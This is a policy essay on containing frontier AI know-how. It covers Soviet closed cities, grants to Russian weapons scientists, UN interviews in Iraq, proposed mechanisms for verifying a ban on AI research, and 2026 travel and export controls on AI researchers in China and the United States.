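Brown estimates that each plant released two to four times as much radioactive material as the Chernobyl disaster, mostly through normal operation. Under pressure to produce more, managers processed uranium fuel before it had cooled for the recommended 90 days, which released far more radioactive iodine. From 1949 to 1951 the Soviet plant dumped much of its waste in the Techa River, which 28,000 people downstream used for drinking, washing and farming. When people fell ill, officials blamed alcohol, inbreeding or fear of radiation.

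The cities' health statistics hid the problem because residents were mostly young and well fed, with good doctors, and so looked healthier than the national average. The temporary workers who cleaned up spills often received the highest doses, but nobody monitored them, and they took their illnesses elsewhere when they left. In the Carnegie Council's *Plutopia* (2017), Brown says that residents "gave up their civil and biological rights for consumer rights". In Richland, they could not own their homes or govern their town.

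Plutonium production caused the radiation, and the cities' isolation made it easier to conceal. An isolated AI project would not release radiation, but it would have similar opportunities to hide accidents with its models. Staff who depended on the project for their homes and their children's schools would also have more to lose by reporting an accident.

Secrecy also hindered the work. Groves forbade the scientists at Los Alamos to discuss the other sites' production schedules, although they needed that information. Truslow found that staff had arranged many matters orally and destroyed some records for security, which left gaps in the official history.

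The Soviet science cities did well economically despite their isolation. *The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies* (Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, 2022) compares Russia's science cities with places that were similar when the state founded the science cities. Today the science cities produce more innovation, are more productive, have more highly skilled workers and pay them better. The paper attributes this to skilled people staying on and to the benefits of working near one another, and it rules out differences in the use of public resources as the cause. According to the paper's 2018 version, the advantages survived massive cuts in state research funding.

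The comparison is fairly convincing because Soviet leaders chose the locations largely for political and military reasons, rather than simply picking places that would have prospered anyway. But Siddiqi points out that science cities and closed cities only partly overlap. The study therefore measures the effect of concentrating researchers in one place, and provides little evidence about the effect of confining them there.

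### After the money stopped

State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. Many leading scientists took jobs in the United States and Europe, and thousands of others left science, according to Dezhina and Graham (2002). In the closed cities, budgets shrank and the guards' pay fell along with everyone else's. Vladimir Nechai, the director of the weapons laboratory at Chelyabinsk-70, killed himself in 1996 after months of being unable to pay his staff properly.

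The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment worried about hardship and low morale among people who knew weapons secrets. Senator Sam Nunn warned in 1991 that Soviet scientists might sell their services to the highest bidder, and he and Senator Richard Lugar sponsored a law to pay for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. This effort led to the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which had a sister centre in Kiev and gave weapons scientists grants for civilian research. According to the Congressional Research Service (2005), the grants were meant to keep the scientists from selling their knowledge.

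Deborah Ball, a security analyst at Livermore, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber collected the best evidence on whether grants changed scientists' intentions. They surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, and about a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq (Ball and Gerber 2005, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*).

Ball gave more detail in a 2004 lecture, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. Half of the respondents had received Western grants, and 12% of them would consider such a move, compared with 25% of those who had never applied or whose applications had failed. If each group had about 300 people, the standard error of the difference is

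$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{301} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{301}} \approx 0.031$$

or about 3 percentage points, so chance is a poor explanation for a gap of 13. Grants from Russian sources had no such effect, according to the survey's conference paper. Older scientists, women and those living near Moscow were less willing to go. Past weapons work made no difference. Most respondents supported controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad.

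The survey has several weaknesses. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, so the sample left out the nuclear weapons laboratories in the closed cities. The ISTC programme funded the survey to evaluate its own work. Scientists who won grants may have had better careers at home even without them. Someone who would "consider" a job in Iran may be very unlikely to accept one. Scientists seriously planning to go might also not say so in a survey.

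Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, studied a different programme, in which the financier George Soros gave grants to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists. Eligibility depended on a formula with a cut-off, so she could compare scientists just above the line with those just below it, who should have been similar except for the money. She found that the grants more than doubled publications among these scientists and persuaded more of them to stay in science, with long-lasting effects. She did not study weapons proliferation, but her results make it more plausible that grants kept weapons scientists in civilian research.

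### Who actually sold their knowledge

According to *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000), few Russian weapons scientists had sold secrets by 2000, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories, many to become traders and handymen. The known cases are mostly attempts or disputed claims. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a bioweapons institute, wrote in his memoir that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in 1992 because he was desperate for work. *The American Prospect* repeats a journalist's account that authorities at the airport stopped a busload of scientists bound for North Korea.

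The most serious allegation concerns Vyacheslav Danilenko, who worked at Nechai's laboratory for three decades until 1989. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency claimed that an outside expert had given Iran important help towards a nuclear weapon. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) reports that other sources identified the expert as Danilenko, who denied helping the nuclear programme and said his work at the institute had nothing to do with weapons.

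Weapons expertise may have spread more than the record suggested. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reported that about 300 former bioweapons scientists had emigrated, but nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern. Scientists could also pass on their skills without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned about Russian institutes that trained foreign specialists, and the Russian government closed one course for Iranian students in 1998. A 1996 National Academies assessment of the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) noted that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do serious damage, and that grants could not prevent determined espionage.

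The feared exodus of weapons scientists to hostile states doesn't seem to have happened. Grants probably helped, as did patriotism, family ties and reluctance to live in North Korea. A wealthy country that wanted to hire an AI project's staff would not face that last obstacle.

### A closed city for AI

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* comes close to proposing a Los Alamos for AI. He expects a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location once the US government takes charge. He also recommends research in secure rooms, extreme vetting, constant monitoring and much less freedom to leave. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, objects to an American crash programme because rivals would probably sabotage it rather than let one country win a monopoly. A single well-known site would presumably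 make sabotage easier.

Physicists had to go to Los Alamos to work with plutonium and test explosives. AI researchers can run experiments on chips thousands of miles away, so a government that wanted to keep them at one site would have to ban remote work. Under a ban, the project would lose people who refused to move, as Rabi did, but remote access would give thieves another way in. Unlike physicists, who couldn't get plutonium on their own, AI researchers who left the site could also continue their work on rented chips, at least on a small scale.

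Los Alamos also gathered its scientists before they had worked out how to build the bomb, whereas an AI site would open after thousands of people in several companies and countries had learned to do frontier training. Isolating the site could protect only what the project discovered later. To contain older know-how, a government would need to cover people who had never lived there, perhaps through something like the employment monitoring in MIRI's draft.

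The bargain that worked in Ozersk would be much harder to offer AI researchers. Good housing and full shops were valuable in a poor country, but leading AI researchers can already get both. Cash might work better. Paying 150 key people $10 million each would cost $1.5 billion a year, which a large state could afford, and an exclusive regime would remove most of the competing jobs at home. The project could also offer access to the largest chip clusters, which some researchers may value more than money. It would still have to persuade people to accept censored mail and restricted travel, possibly for decades, without a world war to justify them.

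Under a halt, there would be no exciting work to offer researchers in closed cities, so ISTC-style grants are the closer precedent. In the 1990s a modest grant could rescue a Russian scientist whose salary had collapsed, but a former AI developer may have a lucrative offer from another industry or country. The payments would also have to continue for as long as the halt lasted. If a later government cut them, thousands of experts would become discontented at about the same time.

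## How AI researchers could be monitored

A closed site covers only the people who live there. A government would have to watch companies, universities and individuals, including those in rival countries, to find out whether anyone else was still doing forbidden AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help. Aaron Scher works at MIRI and is the first author of its draft agreement. He asks how a treaty's members could check that nobody was doing banned research, but leaves open which research the treaty should ban.

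Scher has three kinds of violator in mind. A government might run a secret project with good security and data centres unknown to inspectors. A known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, highly skilled and generally law-abiding, might continue some banned work. Rogue academics and others with few resources might carry on out of conviction, though he expects them to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a new approach.

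The 28 mechanisms fall into four groups. Eight are for finding covert projects, and twelve are for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors. Five check what known AI chips are doing, and three are meant to stop algorithms, data and AI systems that can do research from being developed or spreading. Scher accepts that five of the 28, such as public statements by leaders and training for researchers, are not verification in the usual sense.

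### What an experiment leaves to be seen

A researcher can think about algorithms without leaving any trace, but needs chips to test most ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, took 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the hardware and computation used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. About half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight older chips. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, could repeat them in an hour or two. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

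Barnett probably understates how much computation researchers used. Published papers rarely mention failed experiments, and the larger tests that confirm an idea often come later. He also had no data on the private methods of closed companies. The FLOP used also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost no computation. If the trends continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, which are much harder to hide. But researchers with fewer chips might work more carefully, or look for ideas that need less computation to test.

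A small experiment can also fail to show how good an idea is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, but 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Most other improvements the paper tested gave small gains that did not grow with scale. It estimates that the transformer and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training text account for 88% of the progress it could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The largest models tested had only about 29 million parameters, so the 88% figure depends on a long extrapolation.

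*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the same idea:

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

Here $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computation used in training. Once $A$ is larger than $T$, better algorithms don't increase capability until the developer gets more chips. If AI development worked this way, a hidden team with a small cluster would gain little from its discoveries unless it moved to a large cluster, where inspectors could examine its code.

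However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because their budgets were growing. A team confined to 16 chips would look for algorithms that work on 16 chips. Monitoring large clusters is therefore worthwhile, but small clusters may not be harmless.

### Inspectors inside AI companies

Scher cites precedents for most of the methods aimed at people. The last column below is an inference from how each method works.

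| Method | Precedent | Whom it would mainly catch |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower rewards and asylum | US securities regulator's reward programme | Secret projects and companies with many staff |
| Interviews | Chemical Weapons Convention | Secret projects, if people can speak freely |
| Resident auditors | Inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978 | Known companies |
| Monitoring software on work devices | Security software in companies and classified workplaces | Staff of known companies |
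| Signed attestations | Executives' certification of US company accounts | Companies whose staff won't lie |
| Review before publication | US Invention Secrecy Act | Academics and companies that break the rules by accident |
| Intelligence gathering | Past searches for secret weapons programmes | Secret state projects |
| Sting operations | Drug, terrorism and weapons cases | Individuals and chip owners willing to help a secret project |

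Resident auditors would work full-time inside a company on behalf of the international inspectorate. Monitoring software would record what researchers did on their work computers, and automated analysis could keep most of the records private. Many employers already use such software, but without outside inspectors overseeing it. A researcher could evade it by using a personal laptop. Scher suggests making people work in secure rooms without their own devices if that became a problem.

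Article IX of MIRI's draft provides for monitoring researchers' employment status, but employment records are not a separate item among the 28 mechanisms. Scher comes closest, proposing to borrow the methods companies use to catch staff with a secret second job, such as checking badge records and network activity. Intelligence agencies could also look for unusual hiring in financial records. A company might give inspectors a false staff list, so Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the list with publications and social media, and testing whether people know what their supposed jobs require.

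Five or more employees from different divisions would regularly sign an attestation that no restricted research was under way or planned. This is cheap, and each signer is another person who would have to lie to hide such research. Scher thinks a highly competent adversary would still get the signatures.

Researchers could also register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publishing them. Such reviews would mainly prevent accidents, because someone who meant to cheat would not submit the work. But they would make it harder for a cheat to claim ignorance. The reviewers' main difficulty would be predicting what a piece of research might lead to.

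For known companies, Scher prefers automated code review to most of these methods. An AI system would read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to human inspectors, so the company could keep its other secrets. But inspectors would need proof that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

### Whistleblowers, spies and stings

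Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects, which won't admit auditors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government running a secret AI project would be unlikely to pay a fine, so treaty members would probably have to fund the rewards themselves. Scher would also extend asylum to a whistleblower's family, since the government could otherwise punish them in the whistleblower's place.

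Baker and colleagues point out that many people besides AI researchers might know about a violation. Officials have to order it, builders and maintenance staff see the data centre, and suppliers provide chips and electricity. Accountants and lawyers may also notice signs of it. Faking the technical checks on chips could require hardware security researchers. One expert told the RAND team that the United States had only 100 to 200 of them, so it might be feasible to give most of the leading ones a chance to report a violation.

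They also worked out how an employee could report a violation when the state controls the phones and the internet:

- The company regularly sends relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors have secured.
- Every visit lasts the same time, so nobody can identify a whistleblower by a longer conversation.
- The employee reads the company's declarations about their own work on a supervised computer. Neither the inspectors nor the company's representative can see the screen.
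- The employee tells the inspectors whether the declarations are accurate. Limits agreed in advance prevent them from passing on models, data or code.

An engineer might notice a false declaration without knowing what it was meant to hide. Inspectors would pay rewards only for allegations they could confirm independently, which would discourage false ones. Baker and colleagues admit that these measures might fail against a state whose staff were loyal and each knew only a small part of the project.

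The chance that someone will report a secret project, like the chance that its secrets will leak, depends heavily on the size of the group. If each member independently had a 1% chance of reporting the project in any year, a 300-person project would have about a 5% chance of going unreported for a year, and a 10-person project about 90%. A government would choose loyal people for a secret project, so the chance of silence could be much higher. Whistleblowing is therefore a poor way to find a few academics, and it would become less effective if AI systems replaced most of the staff.

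Intelligence agencies could intercept communications, recruit informants and look for payments for chip rentals. Scher expects AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because its only substantial physical inputs are data centres and chips. However, academics who reject the ban on principle may want to publish banned research, so inspectors could monitor new papers, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear science.

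According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Smaller countries could likewise rely on the United States and China to watch each other. That would work only as long as the two remained suspicious of each other.

In a sting, an undercover officer might offer a researcher a job in a fictitious secret project, or ask a chip owner to rent out chips illegally. A few publicised cases could make researchers suspect that real recruiters' offers are traps. Stings could also tempt people who would otherwise never have broken the rules.

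### Interviewing Iraqi scientists

UN weapons inspections in Iraq show how hard it can be to interview people who fear their own government. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq denied that it had ever had a biological weapons programme. Hans Blix, head of the IAEA at the time, later told Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010) that the UN's inspectors were on the track of the programme, but that the breakthrough came in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan and admitted that it had existed. The IAEA did better with nuclear weapons, and eventually got a clear picture of the whole programme through interviews and even seminars with Iraqi scientists.

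Inspections resumed in November 2002 under a new body, UNMOVIC, led by Blix. The Security Council had given inspectors the right to interview people without Iraqi officials present, inside or outside the country. By 28 January 2003, UNMOVIC had asked 16 people for private interviews and held none. IAEA (2003) reported that one man came to the hotel with an official and insisted on a witness. Private interviews then began. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* reports that some lasted two and a half to four hours. On 7 March, in a speech transcribed by CNN (2003), Blix said that 10 of the 38 people asked had accepted on the UN's terms. The final count was 14 interviews out of 54 requested, according to Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

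The IAEA's interviewees also resisted private interviews. They first demanded an Iraqi observer, and later agreed to come alone if someone taped the conversation, presumably so they could prove to their government what they had said. Only two accepted a private interview without a tape. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the IAEA still found most of the interviews very helpful. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee interviews, but this would bring back the official observers whom UN inspectors had tried to keep out.

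Blix thought a long series of refusals could only mean intimidation, but intimidation did not mean that Iraq still had the weapons. Saddam had ordered their destruction in 1991, mostly without inviting inspectors to watch, so frightened scientists in 2003 may have had little to hide. Iraq's earlier lies had made its later denials almost impossible to believe. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* concluded that requiring a country to prove a negative leads to endless inspections. A government that had really stopped its AI research could have the same problem, especially if it had cheated before.

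Interviews abroad could have protected witnesses, but they created other problems. Cyprus agreed to host the interviews but not to grant asylum, although Britain and the United States had offered to take the scientists and their families. Time's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* reported that Blix said the UN would not abduct anyone or act as a "defection agency". People who want asylum may also tell interviewers what the interviewers hope to hear. Blix later accused the American and British governments of trusting too uncritically in Iraqi defectors who wanted to bring down Saddam, according to an article published by the IAEA. But Kamel was also a defector, and his admission was true, so inspectors would need another way to check defectors' claims.

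Close ties to intelligence agencies can also ruin an inspectorate. Some members of the UN's first inspection teams came from national intelligence services and also worked for them during the inspections. Press reports of this discredited the whole organisation. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that UNMOVIC would accept intelligence from governments but give none back. An AI inspectorate would need a similar rule, because it would depend on tips from the countries whose companies it inspected.

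Even so, the inspections seem to have had a deterrent effect. UNMOVIC found that Iraq stopped some hidden missile projects once monitoring was fully in place, then resumed work on banned missiles between 1999 and 2002, while the inspectors were away. UNMOVIC was an inspection body assessing inspections, but Kamel and other senior Iraqis had also said that inspections deterred them.

### False alarms among 20,000 researchers

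Scher would fund research into lie detection and use it as an extra check on what researchers and officials say. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing the technology because governments could abuse it. There is a statistical problem as well. Suppose inspectors test 20,000 researchers, of whom 20 are secretly violating the ban. The test flags 80% of violators and 16% of everyone else. It catches 16 violators but also flags about 3,200 innocent people, so the chance that a flagged person is guilty is

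$$\frac{0.8 \times 20}{0.8 \times 20 + 0.16 \times 19{,}980} \approx 0.005$$

or about 1 in 200. If each case took an investigator a month, clearing them all would occupy about 270 investigators for a year.

The error rates come from an example in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, which imagined 10 spies among 10,000 employees. The review judged real polygraphs to be less accurate than that. Inspectors could require a stronger result before flagging anyone. At the same level of accuracy, this would cut the false alarms to about 80 but catch only 4 of the 20 violators. The review also warned that people might learn to beat the test, and trained agents would have the most reason to try.

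The National Research Council stressed that the same arithmetic applies to any test of similar accuracy. It would therefore apply to an interviewer's impressions and to software that flags suspicious behaviour. Even a program that flagged one in 1,000 innocent people each day would produce about 20 false alarms a day among 20,000 researchers. False alarms can damage careers and morale, and may drive good people out of permitted work. Those who left might then be more open to offers from abroad.

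The same test works much better on people whom inspectors already have good reason to suspect. If half the people tested are guilty, about 83% of those flagged will be guilty. A regime should therefore start with a whistleblower's report or an unexplained use of chips, and test only the people involved. The US Department of Energy similarly narrowed the criteria for its polygraph programme. The number of employees covered fell from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

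Screening everyone may still deter some violations and prompt some confessions, as long as people believe the test works. The National Research Council thought this likely, but warned that officials who also believed in the test could relax other precautions. If the test flagged an AI researcher, investigators could examine that person's code and chip records. These would be less useful against a project running on chips that investigators didn't know about.

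### How much research would continue

Enforcers of a ban would not need to catch everyone, because most people and companies obey laws and investors would withdraw their money. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to about 1–10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced.

If the guess is right, progress could slow greatly. At MIRI's threefold yearly rate, the computation needed falls a hundredfold in 4.2 years. If 10% of the effort remained and progress slowed in proportion, the same fall would take 42 years. Progress might slow less than that, because the remaining tenth might include the ablest people and some of the work that stopped would have duplicated other work. If the rate of progress varied with the square root of effort, the fall would take about 13 years. Both figures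 are rough and ignore the loss of computing power for experiments, which would slow progress further.

Scher's guess also covers total research effort, regardless of who does it. Criminal penalties may persuade nearly every company and academic to stop, but they would do little to deter a government that has secretly ordered its own scientists to continue. Most of the remaining research might then be in the best-hidden projects.

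He remains unsure how easy it would be to verify a research ban, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He also warns that governments could use these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower programmes pose little risk of this, and governments could set them up quickly. Monitoring software and secure workrooms would give officials much more power over people who had done nothing wrong.

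## Controls already placed on AI and chip workers

By late 2026 China was reportedly requiring some leading AI researchers at private companies to get permission before going abroad, and the United States had briefly barred Anthropic's foreign staff from two of the company's own models. South Korea, Taiwan and many employers had older controls.

### China's travel approvals and exit bans

Chinese authorities have published some of their controls. Others are known only from news reports that rely on unnamed sources.

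| Control | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States | 2025 | Unnamed sources |
| Approval before foreign travel for leading AI staff at private firms | Reported May 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Ban on investors moving controlled technology abroad by posting staff there | In force 1 July 2026 | Published regulation |
| Exit bans for breaking technology-export rules | In force 15 September 2026 | Published regulation |
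| Approval before foreign travel for some families | Reported 28 September 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Proposed 16 October 2026 | Published draft |

The Wall Street Journal reported the 2025 travel advice, which stopped short of a ban. Some engineers at private firms also had to report their trips. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that agencies had begun to require approval before travel, and The Straits Times carried the story as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The people affected include founders, researchers and executives at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Officials reportedly choose them for their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and state executives, but extending such limits to private firms is unusual. The government now has a list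 of people with valuable know-how, much like the one that Article IX of MIRI's draft would need, though the number of people on it is not public.

In late September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) says officials had already notified several people. A researcher whose family must stay behind has a strong reason to come back. The Hong Kong news agency etnet ran the story on 28 September, but its report repeated Bloomberg's and is not independent confirmation. China's industry ministry did not answer questions about either report.

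Article 4 of the exit-ban regulation, whose official text was published as Xinhua's *受权发布丨国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), allows the commerce ministry and other authorities to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Bans on some other grounds last from six months to three years, but the article sets no time limit for bans on this ground. Article 6 requires officials to tell the person in writing why they imposed the ban and how to challenge it, unless doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Because of this exception, some people may first learn of a ban at the airport.

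China's internet regulator said the rules did not target ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, thought only actual cases would show outsiders how broadly officials interpret the rules. Mondaq's *China Links Export Controls To Exit Bans*, a law firm's analysis, found that the government had issued no implementing rules.

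Formally, an exit ban requires a violation, whereas the approval list reportedly covers people who have done nothing wrong. An approval list would be more relevant to an exclusive regime, because most people who know how to train a frontier model have broken no law. Even before the new regulation, the Chinese government could stop people from leaving. It reportedly barred two co-founders of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving the country while it investigated Meta's $2 billion purchase of the firm. It later ordered Meta to undo the deal.

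There are no public figures on how many people these measures have stopped or how much know-how they have kept in China. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious engineers might go abroad earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important. If so, China would lose some future experts even if the list kept current ones from leaving.

### When a job abroad counts as an export

Whether China can impose an exit ban for a technology-export violation depends on which technology it controls, and the government has been widening that category. Its outbound-investment rules, described in Sing Tao Headline's *国务院颁「对外投资规定」 可禁货物或技术出口 最高罚款10%投资额* (2026), forbid investors to transfer prohibited technology by posting technical staff abroad, organising people to work there, giving guidance across borders or training people. Investors need a licence to transfer restricted technology in these ways.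 A start-up that wanted to follow Manus to Singapore with its engineers might therefore need government permission first.

The October draft would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, including the weights and source code of certain large models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the models covered are those trained on "important data" that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would fall below the size threshold but might qualify by rank. Public consultation ran until 15 November, and exporters had to register certain transfers in the meantime, according to FinanzNachrichten's *China Proposes Export Controls On 23 AI Technologies Amid U.S. Tech Rivalry* (2026).

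The draft leaves publication almost untouched. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that technology already made public through papers or open-source release would stay outside the controls. New open-source releases would get quick automatic licences. DeepSeek could publish a method while its engineers needed permission to travel to a conference about it. This makes sense if officials mainly want to keep tacit skill and unpublished work in China, but a halt would have to stop the papers as well.

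### Deemed exports and technology control plans

American rules mostly restrict what people may receive. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country. The company may therefore need a licence to show a Chinese engineer in California a file that American colleagues can open freely. The rule does not cover permanent residents or published information.

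Employers use a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may see what. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) lists the elements the Commerce Department looks for: management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. If an employee needs controlled technology, the company applies for a licence for that person and attaches a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The employee may not do the work until the licence arrives. Nationals of partner countries can often use an exemption, but Chinese nationals have no comparable one, and the government's policy is to refuse them access to weapons-related technical data.

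AI makes such plans harder to run because a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. A foreign employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon may receive a response that legally counts as an export. Just Security therefore recommends logging staff prompts to internal models and the models' responses, and excluding some employees from a few weapons-related tests.

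The rule leaves a large gap in containment because it applies only to technology on the government's control lists, which mostly omit ordinary methods for training language models. The Biden administration added some model weights in January 2025, but within months the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule that added them. A control plan also cannot erase what someone learned through lawful access. The American rules leave that person free to fly home after resigning, although passing on controlled technology there could still be an offence.

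### The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026

In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners worldwide, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) quotes the order's reference to "deemed export", and *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026) quotes its threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

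Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company called the flaw narrow and said other public models could do the same things. It couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

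The foreign staff were allowed to use Mythos 5 again after two weeks. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted them and a list of approved organisations on 26 June. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

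The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce often tells companies by private letter that a particular export needs a licence, mostly for chip equipment going to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for treating a model itself as controlled technology. Commerce had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. (China's October draft likewise exempts remote access.) A customer with employees in Canada sued, and a congressional letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), called the order a significant new use of export controls. The government withdrew the order after 18 days, so its legality may never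 be fully tested.

The order did almost nothing to contain know-how. A foreign researcher who had helped train Mythos 5 lost access to the finished model but remembered how the team had made it. The order mainly showed how fast a government could stop such people from working, without a hearing or a published rule. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models at all American companies but dropped the idea after the industry objected, according to Just Security's article on vetting, which cites The Information.

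### Vetting under NSPM-11

About a week before the letter, President Trump had signed a memorandum that took the opposite approach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. Officials may offer these companies help that includes "assisting with personnel vetting". No company has to accept, and the memorandum does not require anyone to undergo vetting.

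Just Security proposes that companies match the depth of each employee's vetting to the damage that person could do. Most staff would need only a check against government lists. People who query unreleased models would answer questions about regular travel, business ties and continuing contacts in countries of concern. The few who could copy raw weights would go through something close to a security clearance, with continuous checks afterwards. This approach would cost much less than screening every AI researcher and produce fewer false alarms.

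State law makes it harder to screen job applicants for foreign influence. When a Californian employer commissions an outside investigation of an applicant, it must describe the inquiry to them, get their written consent and let them request a copy of the report. A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because nobody wants to give a counterintelligence assessment to the person it covers. Government vetting might avoid the problem, since officials would keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation, but applicants would then know even less about why a job offer was withdrawn.

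Companies have meanwhile begun to tighten their own security. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects, and that in August an executive moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. Prosecutors say he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. If the charges are true, a check at hiring might not have been enough. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November both OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies.

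### Americans in Chinese chip plants

The United States does restrict how its citizens may use their skills abroad in one neighbouring field, chipmaking. Since October 2022, a Commerce Department rule has required US persons (citizens, permanent residents and anyone physically in the United States) to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips at plants in China. The rule covers logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, and the more advanced kinds of memory. "Support" includes servicing machines and arranging shipments, so an engineer could break the rule without revealing any secret.

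Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and US equipment makers pulled engineers out of Chinese plants. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Some of them had to choose between their jobs and their US citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese equipment maker AMEC after a career in Silicon Valley, went back to Chinese citizenship, according to company filings in 2025. In 2023 the Commerce Department exempted most Americans who work for companies based in the United States or allied countries.

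The rule evidently changed where people worked, but its effect on Chinese chip-making is harder to judge because Commerce restricted the sale of machines on the same day. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC still supplied a 7-nanometre chip for a Huawei phone released in August 2023. MIRI's proposal to forbid citizens of member states from assisting banned AI research anywhere would work similarly. Yin's case suggests that people who value their citizenship would comply, but that some of the most committed would give it up.

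### South Korea and Taiwan

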